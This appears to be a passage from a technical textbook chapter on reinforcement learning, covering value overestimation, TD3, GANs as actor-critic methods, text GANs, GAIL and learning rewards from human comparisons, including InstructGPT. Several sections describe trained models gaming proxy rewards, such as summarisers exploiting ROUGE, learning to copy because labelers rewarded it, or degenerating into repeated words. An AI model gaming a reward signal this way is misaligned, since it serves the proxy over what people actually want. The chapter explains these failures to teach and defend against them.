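The target is then too high by γc. When the actions have very different values, the error is smaller, because noise rarely changes which action has the highest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less overestimation in games, where few moves are good, than in robot navigation, where many movements lead to positions of roughly equal value.

The next update copies the inflated value into the state before it and adds a new overestimate, c. If every state has the same overestimate, the total error e satisfies e = γ(c + e), which gives e = γc/(1 − γ). With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, c is 0.067, but the error builds up to 1.27.

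An error of the same size everywhere wouldn't change which action looks best. Thrun and Schwartz showed how overestimation can still ruin the policy when the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. A state one step further from the goal should have a slightly lower value because of the discount. With the same figures, the last step before the goal is worth 1, but the estimate for the step before that is 0.95 × (1 + 0.067), or 1.01, so the values no longer guide the program towards the goal. More generally, they expect Q-learning to fail if this overestimation occurs at every step and γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 here.

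They tested this with a simulated robot that had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for colliding. Even the most successful of their six kinds of function approximator failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98. With another, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) found even larger errors in simulated roulette. The program could choose among 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or stop playing for a payoff of $0. After each bet it returned to the same table, and the discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 trials, each updating every action, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67.

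Every trial gave a real result, so a lack of ground truth can't explain the error. The step size was 1 on the first trial, 1/2 on the second, and so on, and a lucky win on an early trial raised the estimates for every bet through the maximum in the update. With these step sizes, an error that all the bets share shrinks in proportion to about n^−0.05 over n trials, so roughly half of it remains after 100,000. With step sizes that fell more slowly, the estimates came down to about $9.60, which was still far too high.

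Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and learn them from separate experience. To update A, the program finds the action with the highest estimate in A, but uses B's estimate of its value. Updates to B do the reverse. An action whose estimate in A is too high by chance is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in B, so in the ten-action example the average estimate falls from 1.54 to 0. In the roulette experiment, this method approached the correct values much more quickly than Q-learning did.

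Using separate estimates can make the result too low instead of too high. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Set A picks the wrong action 24% of the time, so B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. The correct maximum is 1, and the ordinary method would give 1.20 on average.

### Taking the lower of two critics

An actor trained through the critic doesn't compare a list of actions, but gradient ascent is also a form of maximisation. It moves the actor towards actions whose value the critic overstates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that both the overestimation and its build-up over successive updates occur in this setting too. Their method, TD3 (short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), trains two critics and uses the lower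 estimate in the target for both:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The ten-action example shows why taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates helps. Suppose the first critic picks the action it rates highest, and the second critic independently estimates the value of the same action. The first estimate averages 1.54 and the second averages 0. The higher of the two is the maximum of eleven independent errors, which averages 1.59. The two estimates add up to 1.54 on average, so the lower one averages −0.05.

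This depends on the critics making different errors. If they made identical ones, the minimum would still be 1.54. Two critics that learn from the same experience, with targets that depend on the same actor, are likely to share some errors, so the real benefit should lie between these two cases.

TD3 also adds a small random change to the action a′ in the target. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, explains that this gives nearby actions similar values, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow, false peak in the critic's estimates. The actor trains to maximise only the first critic's output. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that each actor update relies on more accurate estimates.

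Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym and reported that it outperformed the state of the art in every environment they tried. That result is for the complete method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the second critic.

Using the lower estimate can make values too low, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) proposes a correction. Underestimation is probably less harmful than overestimation because the actor moves away from an underrated action instead of building its policy around it, but the actor may then miss a good action.

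### Correction from new rewards

The critic's overestimates can be corrected naturally if the actor keeps acting in the real environment. The actor tries an action because the critic overrates it and receives less reward than predicted, so the next update lowers the estimate.

In the steering example, suppose the actor has settled at 0.25 and adds some random variation to explore. The critic predicts a value of 0.05 for both 0.15 and 0.35, but when the actor tries them, the true values are −0.02 and −0.12. Training on these results lowers the critic's estimates and makes them favour smaller corrections, so the actor can start moving back towards 0.

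The correction works less well for underestimates, because the actor rarely tries an action that the critic underrates. It also stops if the actor trains only on a fixed record of past behaviour. The actor can then move to actions that the record doesn't contain, and no reward will correct the critic's estimates for them. Even with new rewards, the correction can be slow, as in the roulette experiment. Thrun and Schwartz suggested using more real rewards in each target, since taking the maximum over estimates can't inflate a real reward.

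New rewards can make the critic's predictions more accurate, but they can't correct errors in the reward it is predicting. In the pole-balancing task, the reward depends on the pole actually falling. If a learned reward model supplies the reward instead, even a perfectly accurate critic will reproduce that model's mistakes, and the actor can still overoptimize against them.

### A GAN as an actor-critic method

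In a GAN, too, only one of the two models receives information from the environment, and it passes gradients to the other. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, made this similarity exact by describing a task in which an actor-critic method becomes a GAN:

1. The actor's action is to set every pixel of an image.
2. The environment chooses at random whether to show this image or a real one.
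3. The reward is 1 if the environment shows the real image and 0 if it shows the actor's.
4. The critic receives the image and learns to predict the reward.
5. The actor changes its image in the direction that raises the critic's prediction.

The actor's image doesn't affect what comes next, so the critic only has to predict the immediate reward, which makes it a discriminator.

The match is exact only after a few adjustments. The actor must be *blind*, meaning it doesn't observe the state, because otherwise it could copy the real image. The critic trains on cross-entropy instead of the usual squared error, and the gradients that reach the actor need a corresponding scaling factor. The actor skips its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

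The environment's random choice determines the reward, so the actor's image has no effect on it. If the two kinds of image are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of ½, so the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic's training examples show only which images tend to come with a reward, so it can't learn from them that the actor has no influence over the reward.

In the earlier coin-toss example, the best discriminator gave tails a value of 0.83, which here correctly predicts the reward. The actor responds by producing more tails, but its average reward stays at ½. Each time the actor moves towards a higher prediction, the critic's next update removes some of the advantage.

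Ordinary actors and critics have complementary goals, since a more accurate critic usually helps the actor earn more reward. In Pfau and Vinyals's version of GANs, the critic is still trained only to predict the reward and the actor only to increase it, but the same update rules make them adversaries because the actor can't affect the reward. In Schmidhuber's derivation of GANs from artificial curiosity, the controller and world model are adversaries from the start, because the controller is rewarded for the world model's errors.

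When an actor can observe the full state, some optimal policy always takes the same action in each state. A generator, by contrast, has to match the whole distribution of the data, so its outputs must stay random. If it always produced the same image, it would have collapsed.

Pfau and Vinyals hoped the connection would help researchers in each field borrow the other's methods for stabilising training. Their comparison shows that few of these methods had carried over by 2016.

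| Method | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing one model when it gets too far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | Yes | No |
| Historical averaging | Yes | No |
| Minibatch discrimination | Yes | No |
| Replay buffers | No | Yes |
| Entropy regularisation | No | Yes |
| Compatible critics | No | Yes |
| Target networks | Not applicable | Yes |

"Yes" means that the method had improved training, and "no" mostly means that nobody had yet shown that it did. Only two methods had worked for both GANs and actor-critic training. The first was freezing one of the two networks, which actor-critic researchers had done when the TD error became too large or too small. The second was *batch normalisation*, which rescales a network's internal signals using the averages and spreads of the current batch. It had helped GANs, and it had helped DDPG on many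 of the tasks researchers tried.

Pfau and Vinyals thought several other methods might transfer between GANs and actor-critic methods. *Label smoothing* replaces a discriminator's targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values, so that it still provides useful gradients when it is confident. It could also help a critic whose rewards are always 0 or 1. *Entropy regularisation* gives an actor a bonus for varied actions, and a similar bonus might prevent mode collapse in GANs. Minibatch discrimination, a GAN method, might encourage an actor to explore when its actions are continuous.

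Other methods depend on features that the two settings don't share. A *target network* is a copy of the critic that is held fixed for a while and used to estimate the value of the next state. A GAN has no next state, so it can't use one. A *compatible* critic is restricted to a mathematical form that gives the actor an unbiased policy gradient once the critic is optimal. In a GAN the true policy gradient is zero, so an unbiased critic would give the generator no training signal.

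A *replay buffer* stores past experience so that the critic can learn from it again. Pfau and Vinyals tried storing old generated images for a GAN's discriminator, but couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions, probably because the discriminator then compares the real data with a mixture of past generators' output. Suppose a coin generator has reached the correct 50% heads, but the stored tosses are 70% heads. The best discriminator gives tails a 0.63 probability of being real and heads only 0.42, which pushes the generator away from 50% and toward tails. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an old record of what followed an action is still accurate after the actor changes, so the critic can keep learning from it.

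## Discriminators as reward for text and for imitation

A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which describes the effect of small changes in the generator's output, but text is made of discrete tokens that can't change by small amounts. A language model computes a probability for every token and then samples one, and the discriminator receives only the sampled token. If training raises the probability of "cat" from 0.40 to 0.41, the sampled token usually stays the same, and otherwise it changes to a different word. The derivative of the sampled token with respect to the generator's weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives the generator no gradient from the discriminator.

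Gulrajani and colleagues gave the discriminator the generator's probabilities instead of sampled tokens. *ACTUAL* (Goyal, Ke and colleagues, 2017) notes that this normally makes the discriminator's task too easy, because real text always puts a probability of 1 on a single token. The Wasserstein loss still provided a usable gradient. Many other text GANs stopped relying on the discriminator's gradients and treated its output as a score.

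### Scoring half-written sentences

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described text generation as reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the finished text is real, and a policy gradient can train the generator using only this number.

Their discriminator could judge only complete texts, and one score at the end gives every token the same credit. To score a token in the middle of a sentence, the generator therefore completes the sentence N times from that point, and the token's score is the average verdict on the results:

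Q(yₜ) = (1/N) Σₙ D(completed sample n)

Suppose the generator has written "The dog" and draws "barked". If four completions get 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, "barked" scores 0.6. Had it drawn "of", the completions might have averaged 0.1. The last token needs no completions, so its score is simply D. The whole procedure is:

1. Train the generator on real text in the ordinary way, to predict each next token.
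2. Generate samples, and train the discriminator to distinguish them from real text.
3. Generate a new text, score each token through completed samples, and update the generator with the policy gradient. Repeat this step g times.
4. Generate fresh samples, mix them with an equal number of real texts, and train the discriminator on the mixture for k passes.
5. Return to step 3.

The completions are expensive. With 20 tokens and 16 completions per position, each training text requires 304 extra samples.

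Yu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data from an "oracle", a network with random weights that produced 10,000 training sequences. The oracle assigns a probability to any sequence, so they scored the generator's output by its average negative log-probability under the oracle, where lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, ordinary training 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to say which of 60 poems people had written. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from a generator with ordinary training.

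Training was unstable when the generator received many updates for each discriminator update. The generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training the discriminator more reduced the instability.

### A critic that predicts the discriminator

Goyal and colleagues replaced the completed samples with a critic. Their method, ACtuAL (Actor-Critic under Adversarial Learning), has three networks. The generator generates the text, the discriminator scores the finished text, and the critic predicts that score from the text so far.

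The critic learns by temporal differences, like the one that predicted when a pole would fall. Its target for a token is the average of its own estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. At the end of the sequence, the target is the discriminator's score. As in other actor-critic methods, using the critic's estimates lowers the variance of the updates but adds some bias. The critic also estimates a value for every token in the vocabulary, so the generator's update can cover all of them instead of only the one it sampled.

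Most of those values are based on little evidence, because the generator almost never draws many of the words in a 10,000-word vocabulary. Goyal and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the critic's values for different words close to their average, and found it essential. They also had to train the generator on real text first, and then the critic with the generator held fixed, because otherwise the signal was too poor for the generator to learn anything meaningful.

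Goyal and colleagues' best results also included a small amount of ordinary training on real text throughout. On a standard collection of news text, the test loss fell from 152.9 to 149.4 for word-level models and from 1.38 to 1.34 bits per character for character-level ones. These small gains measure how well the model predicts real text, not the quality of the text it generates. They compared ACtuAL only with ordinary training, so the results don't show whether a critic works better than completed samples.

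### Imitating an expert from a few recordings

A policy gradient also works when actions affect the discriminator's output through physics that the program can't differentiate. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used this to train simulated bodies to walk and run. The learner has a fixed set of expert recordings and receives no reward from the environment. It can't ask the expert for more examples, which rules out DAgger.

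The simplest method for this setting is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. As with the driver who copied a human, small errors can take the learner to states that the recordings don't cover. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record each state together with the action taken in it.
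2. Update the discriminator to distinguish these pairs from the expert's. Write D for its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs a reward of −ln(1 − D), and make actions more likely if they lead to high total reward.
4. Return to step 1.

A pair with D = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.11, and one with D = 0.9 gets 2.30. Step 3 also limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies in each update, because the gradient estimates are noisy.

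The discriminator judges the state as well as the action. If a learner steers a car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, any action there will probably earn little reward, and training attributes this partly to the earlier steering that took it there. Behavioural cloning can't do this because it treats each decision separately. Ho and Ermon showed that, with an optimal discriminator, the method reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies.

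They tested it on nine control tasks. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each recording contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average rewards for the smallest set of recordings in each of the harder tasks.

| Task | Recordings | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
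| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL matched the expert on three of these tasks with recordings from which behavioural cloning learned little. The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with four recordings did worse than random actions, which scored −43. A bonus for varied actions raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below behavioural cloning.

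Ho and Ermon also tried two older methods that restrict the learned reward to a weighted combination of fixed features. Both did worse than random actions on the Ant task, which suggests that the discriminator's flexibility mattered.

The method needs little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. On HalfCheetah, the learner had about 200 state-action pairs from the expert but needed 25 million of its own, roughly as many as reinforcement learning needs with the true reward. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes GAIL as the best-known adversarial imitation method, and several later methods follow the same approach.

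### The link with inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out what an expert is aiming for from the expert's behaviour. The result is a cost function c, which is low for the kind of behaviour the expert shows. The *maximum-entropy* version assumes that the expert produces a whole sequence of states and actions, τ, with probability

p̃(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum usually has far too many terms to compute, so practical methods train a policy q to produce low-cost sequences and estimate Z from samples.

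Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that one such method is equivalent to a GAN, provided that the discriminator has the form

D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ))

This is the formula for the best discriminator, with the cost-based model p̃ in place of the unknown data distribution. It requires computing q(τ), the generator's probability of producing a given output τ, and building it into the discriminator. Training the discriminator then adjusts only c and Z. Finn and colleagues showed that the discriminator's loss gives c the same gradient as inverse reinforcement learning, and that the best Z is the same sample-based estimate that inverse reinforcement learning uses.

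The generator's side takes one line. Finn and colleagues added the original GAN loss to the non-saturating one, which gives

ln(1 − D) − ln D = ln q − ln p̃ = c + ln q + ln Z

On average, this is the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant, which is what the policy minimises in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The corresponding reward, ln p̃ − ln q, has the same form as MiniLLM's, with a learned model of the expert in place of the teacher.

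In the coin example, the best discriminator's values of 0.36 for heads and 0.83 for tails depend on the generator. When q is built into the discriminator, p̃ only has to match the data, so the best p̃ is 0.5 for both sides even if the generator changes. The cost function therefore describes the expert and is still useful after training. GAIL's discriminator doesn't have this form. Finn and colleagues point out that its cost function can't be recovered, so developers keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

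A model that can compute q can also learn by *maximum-likelihood* training, which makes the real examples as probable as possible. Finn and colleagues argued that a limited model might still do better with adversarial training, because adversarial training is mode-seeking while maximum likelihood is mode-covering. They suggested language as one application.

### Why text GANs lost ground

Later tests on language contradicted the results of the SeqGAN experiments. The oracle score in those experiments averages over the generator's own samples, so it measures their quality but not their variety. A generator that always produced the oracle's most probable sequence would get the best possible score. The experts judged the poems one at a time, so they couldn't detect a lack of variety either.

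Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that lowering the temperature when a trained model generates text is a much easier way to trade variety for quality. The table compares published oracle scores for four text GANs with those of a likelihood-trained model at three temperatures.

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
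| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At the temperature in the last row, the model produces practically the same sequence every time, so it isn't a good generator. To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues generated text from each one at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One model is clearly better than another if its text has higher quality at every level of variety.

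"Language GANs Falling Short" tested 300 configurations of a new text GAN that combined improvements from several papers. The likelihood-trained model got a sixth as many trials but produced better text than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of variety, on both artificial data and news text. A GAN variant that avoided reinforcement learning matched the likelihood-trained model on artificial data but not on real text. At a temperature of 0.8, the likelihood-trained model's news sentences shared more phrases with real news and fewer with one another than LeakGAN's did.

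The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Lower entropy can make a GAN score better on a measure of quality that ignores diversity, even if the GAN has learned nothing new. The best GANs also had long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rate, which kept them close to the pretrained model.

These results weaken the original case for text GANs. Researchers had blamed poor text on *exposure bias*, which arises because a model trains on real text but has to continue its own text when generating. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm on these tasks than the difficulty of adversarial training with discrete tokens. But they used only automatic measures, so their results don't show which text readers would have preferred.

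*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a later GAN that considerably narrowed the gap. The GAN scored slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure that combines quality and variety, but the likelihood-trained model's text appeared more varied on another. By then there was little reason to accept the extra effort and instability of training GANs, although researchers returned to discriminators for language models in 2025 and 2026.

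### A fixed formula as the judge

Translation and summarisation already had automatic scores, so researchers could use reinforcement learning without training a judge. *BLEU*, the usual score for translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. *ROUGE*, the usual score for summaries, has several versions, including ROUGE-2, which is the share of adjacent word pairs in a human summary that also occur in the output.

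Suppose the human summary is "police arrested two men on Friday", which has five pairs of adjacent words. The output "two men arrested police on Friday" contains two of them and scores 0.4, although it reverses who arrested whom. "Officers detained a pair of suspects on Friday" is accurate but contains only one pair, so it scores 0.2. Every example has a human summary as ground truth, but the formula measures only part of what makes a summary good, and it doesn't change when the model starts to exploit what it leaves out.

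Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models directly on BLEU and ROUGE-2. A policy gradient makes little progress when it starts from random weights, because there are too many possible sequences to search, so their method, MIXER, starts with a model already trained on human text. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes the schedule. At first, MIXER uses the score to train the model only on the last few words of each output, and still uses the human text for the earlier words. It then extends the scored part in stages until it covers the whole output.

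MIXER beat ordinary training on summarisation, translation and image captioning, even when the ordinary model used *beam search*, which explores several possible continuations at once and took at least ten times as long. But Ranzato and colleagues deliberately used the test measures as rewards, so the gains don't show that people would find the text better. Human ratings can show this. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), for example, reports that the new system made roughly 60% fewer errors than its predecessor on several language pairs, based on people's side-by-side comparisons.

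*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares models trained on human summaries, on ROUGE alone, and on both. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model had written them. The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest scores on two versions of ROUGE, but the raters found its summaries the least readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves that model's scores out of its comparison for this reason.

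The model trained on both ROUGE and human summaries got the best ratings for readability and relevance, and had a higher ROUGE score than the one trained only on human summaries. Training on human summaries probably helped because it penalises unnatural wording even where ROUGE doesn't.

Another approach is to improve the formula. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combines a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words with a reward for summaries that follow logically from the source. People preferred its summaries to an earlier model's for relevance and readability, but the earlier model hadn't trained on ROUGE, so the human ratings don't show how much the extra rewards improved on ROUGE alone.

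## Learning the reward from human comparisons

Training on ROUGE produced summaries that people found hard to read, and imitation needs someone who can demonstrate the task. But people can often tell which of two attempts is better even if they can't perform the task or write a formula to score it. Asking them to judge every attempt would take too long, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict people's choices and used its predictions as the reward.

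They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the true reward from the program. In the games, they even blacked out the score on the screen. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the environment, and reinforcement learning updated it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program chose pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picked the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
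3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The reward therefore kept changing while the policy learned, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked with the changing discriminator in GAIL.

### One comparison in numbers

A comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If the predicted rewards add up to R_A over clip A and R_B over clip B, the probability that a person prefers A is

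P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose the task is a backflip. Clip A shows an ordinary hop and clip B the start of a flip, but the reward model gives A a total of 1.2 and B a total of 0.4. The formula gives A a 0.69 chance of being preferred. If the person chooses B, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. A gradient step raises R_B and lowers R_A by equal amounts, in proportion to the 0.69 probability the model gave A. With a step size of 0.5, the totals become 0.855 for A and 0.745 for B, and the predicted probability of B rises from 0.31 to 0.47. If the person had chosen A, the totals would have changed less than half as much.

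Adding 5 to both totals would leave the prediction unchanged, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Researchers set the zero point by normalising the scores. The size of the gap between two totals depends on how consistently people prefer one kind of clip to the other. If they prefer it 69% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 0.8, and at 95% it is 2.9. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of a careless answer when one clip is obviously better.

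### Labels throughout training, or only at the start

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The policy never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the method did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewards only the overtaking itself. Labelling took 30 minutes to five hours per task. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which the researchers had no reward function.

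Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, with poor results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A program generated the labels in these runs from the true reward, so human error was not the cause. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained little information about scoring. As with the copied driver, the training data covered only part of what the learner would later encounter.

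### Moving to language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. Labelers chose the best of four texts, so the Bradley–Terry formula had four terms in the denominator instead of two. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive style.

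Summarisation took 60,000 labels, and the result was less convincing. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and labelers slightly preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences. Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human summaries. Labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The policy had learned what the labelers rewarded, but their labels only imperfectly reflected what the researchers wanted.

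The researchers collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. On both summarization datasets, the resulting summaries were preferred about 65% of the time over those from a model trained with labels only on the original model's outputs. The two approaches performed equally well on the two style tasks. Collecting labels throughout training also made poor labelling hard to catch in time, so the researchers recommended collecting them in batches and freezing the reward model between batches.

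In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed this advice and trained the labelers more closely. They used about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model by about five points, to 65%.

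Their reward model also detected errors that ROUGE can miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in "two men arrested police", the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when the better summary was shorter. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while other people preferred the new version 76% of the time.

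### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. **Demonstrations.** GPT-3 trained on answers that labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, on which a reward model with 6 billion parameters trained.
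3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers.

The third stage involves four networks, or four roles if some of them share weights.

| Network | Starting point | What it does | Updated in stage 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Model from stage 1 | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference | Model from stage 1 | Shows how far the policy has moved | No |
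| Reward model | Language model with a new output layer | Scores finished answers | No |
| Value network | Reward model | Predicts the score from an unfinished answer | Yes |

A value head on the policy uses less memory than a separate value network, but Stiennon and colleagues kept the two networks separate because early updates to the value function could damage the policy's pretrained weights. Ziegler and colleagues had tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, but couldn't make it work. The policy trained on 2 million samples and the reward model on at most 60,000, so the reward model needed many passes through its data to keep up with the policy, and it overfitted.

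All three projects used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of answers for several small updates. Write ρ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy drew it, and A for its *advantage*, a measure of how much better the token turned out than the value network predicted. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

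The clip function keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Some of these gains came from the demonstrations, but labelers also preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter model from stage 1 in 73% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

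The reward model predicted the choices of labelers in its training group 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler would. But the training labels prioritized helpfulness, whereas the final evaluations prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

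### Staying near the reference

A policy that maximises the reward model's score alone can end up with nonsense. Without a restraint, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write cheerful text produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference. Write q for the policy's probability of a whole answer y, q₀ for the reference's and r for the reward model's score. For a given prompt, training maximises

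J(q) = E[r(y)] − β KL(q‖q₀) = Σ q(y) [r(y) − β ln(q(y)/q₀(y))]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total:

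q*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/q₀(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r in the objective cancels q₀:

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence has its minimum of zero when q equals q*. The best policy is therefore q*, which keeps the reference's relative probabilities for answers with the same score.

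The earlier example of a flawed judge shows what β does. The judge scored Canberra 1, Sydney 0 and Melbourne 1.2, and the proposer started with probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. The table gives the best policy for several values of β. Only Canberra is correct, so its probability is also the average true score.

| β | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
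| 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A moderate penalty improves the answers despite the judge's error, because the reference model almost never outputs "Melbourne". With a weaker penalty, the error dominates. The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so it does not show when this happens. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern in their summaries.

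Maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from q*. Feedback training is therefore a form of on-policy distillation, with a teacher that combines the reference and the reward model. Nobody can compute this teacher's probabilities directly, since Z sums over every possible answer, but the policy gradient doesn't require Z, which is the same for all answers to a prompt and so acts as part of the baseline. Training may stop well short of the optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues estimated q* for a small model, a significant gap remained after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of it.

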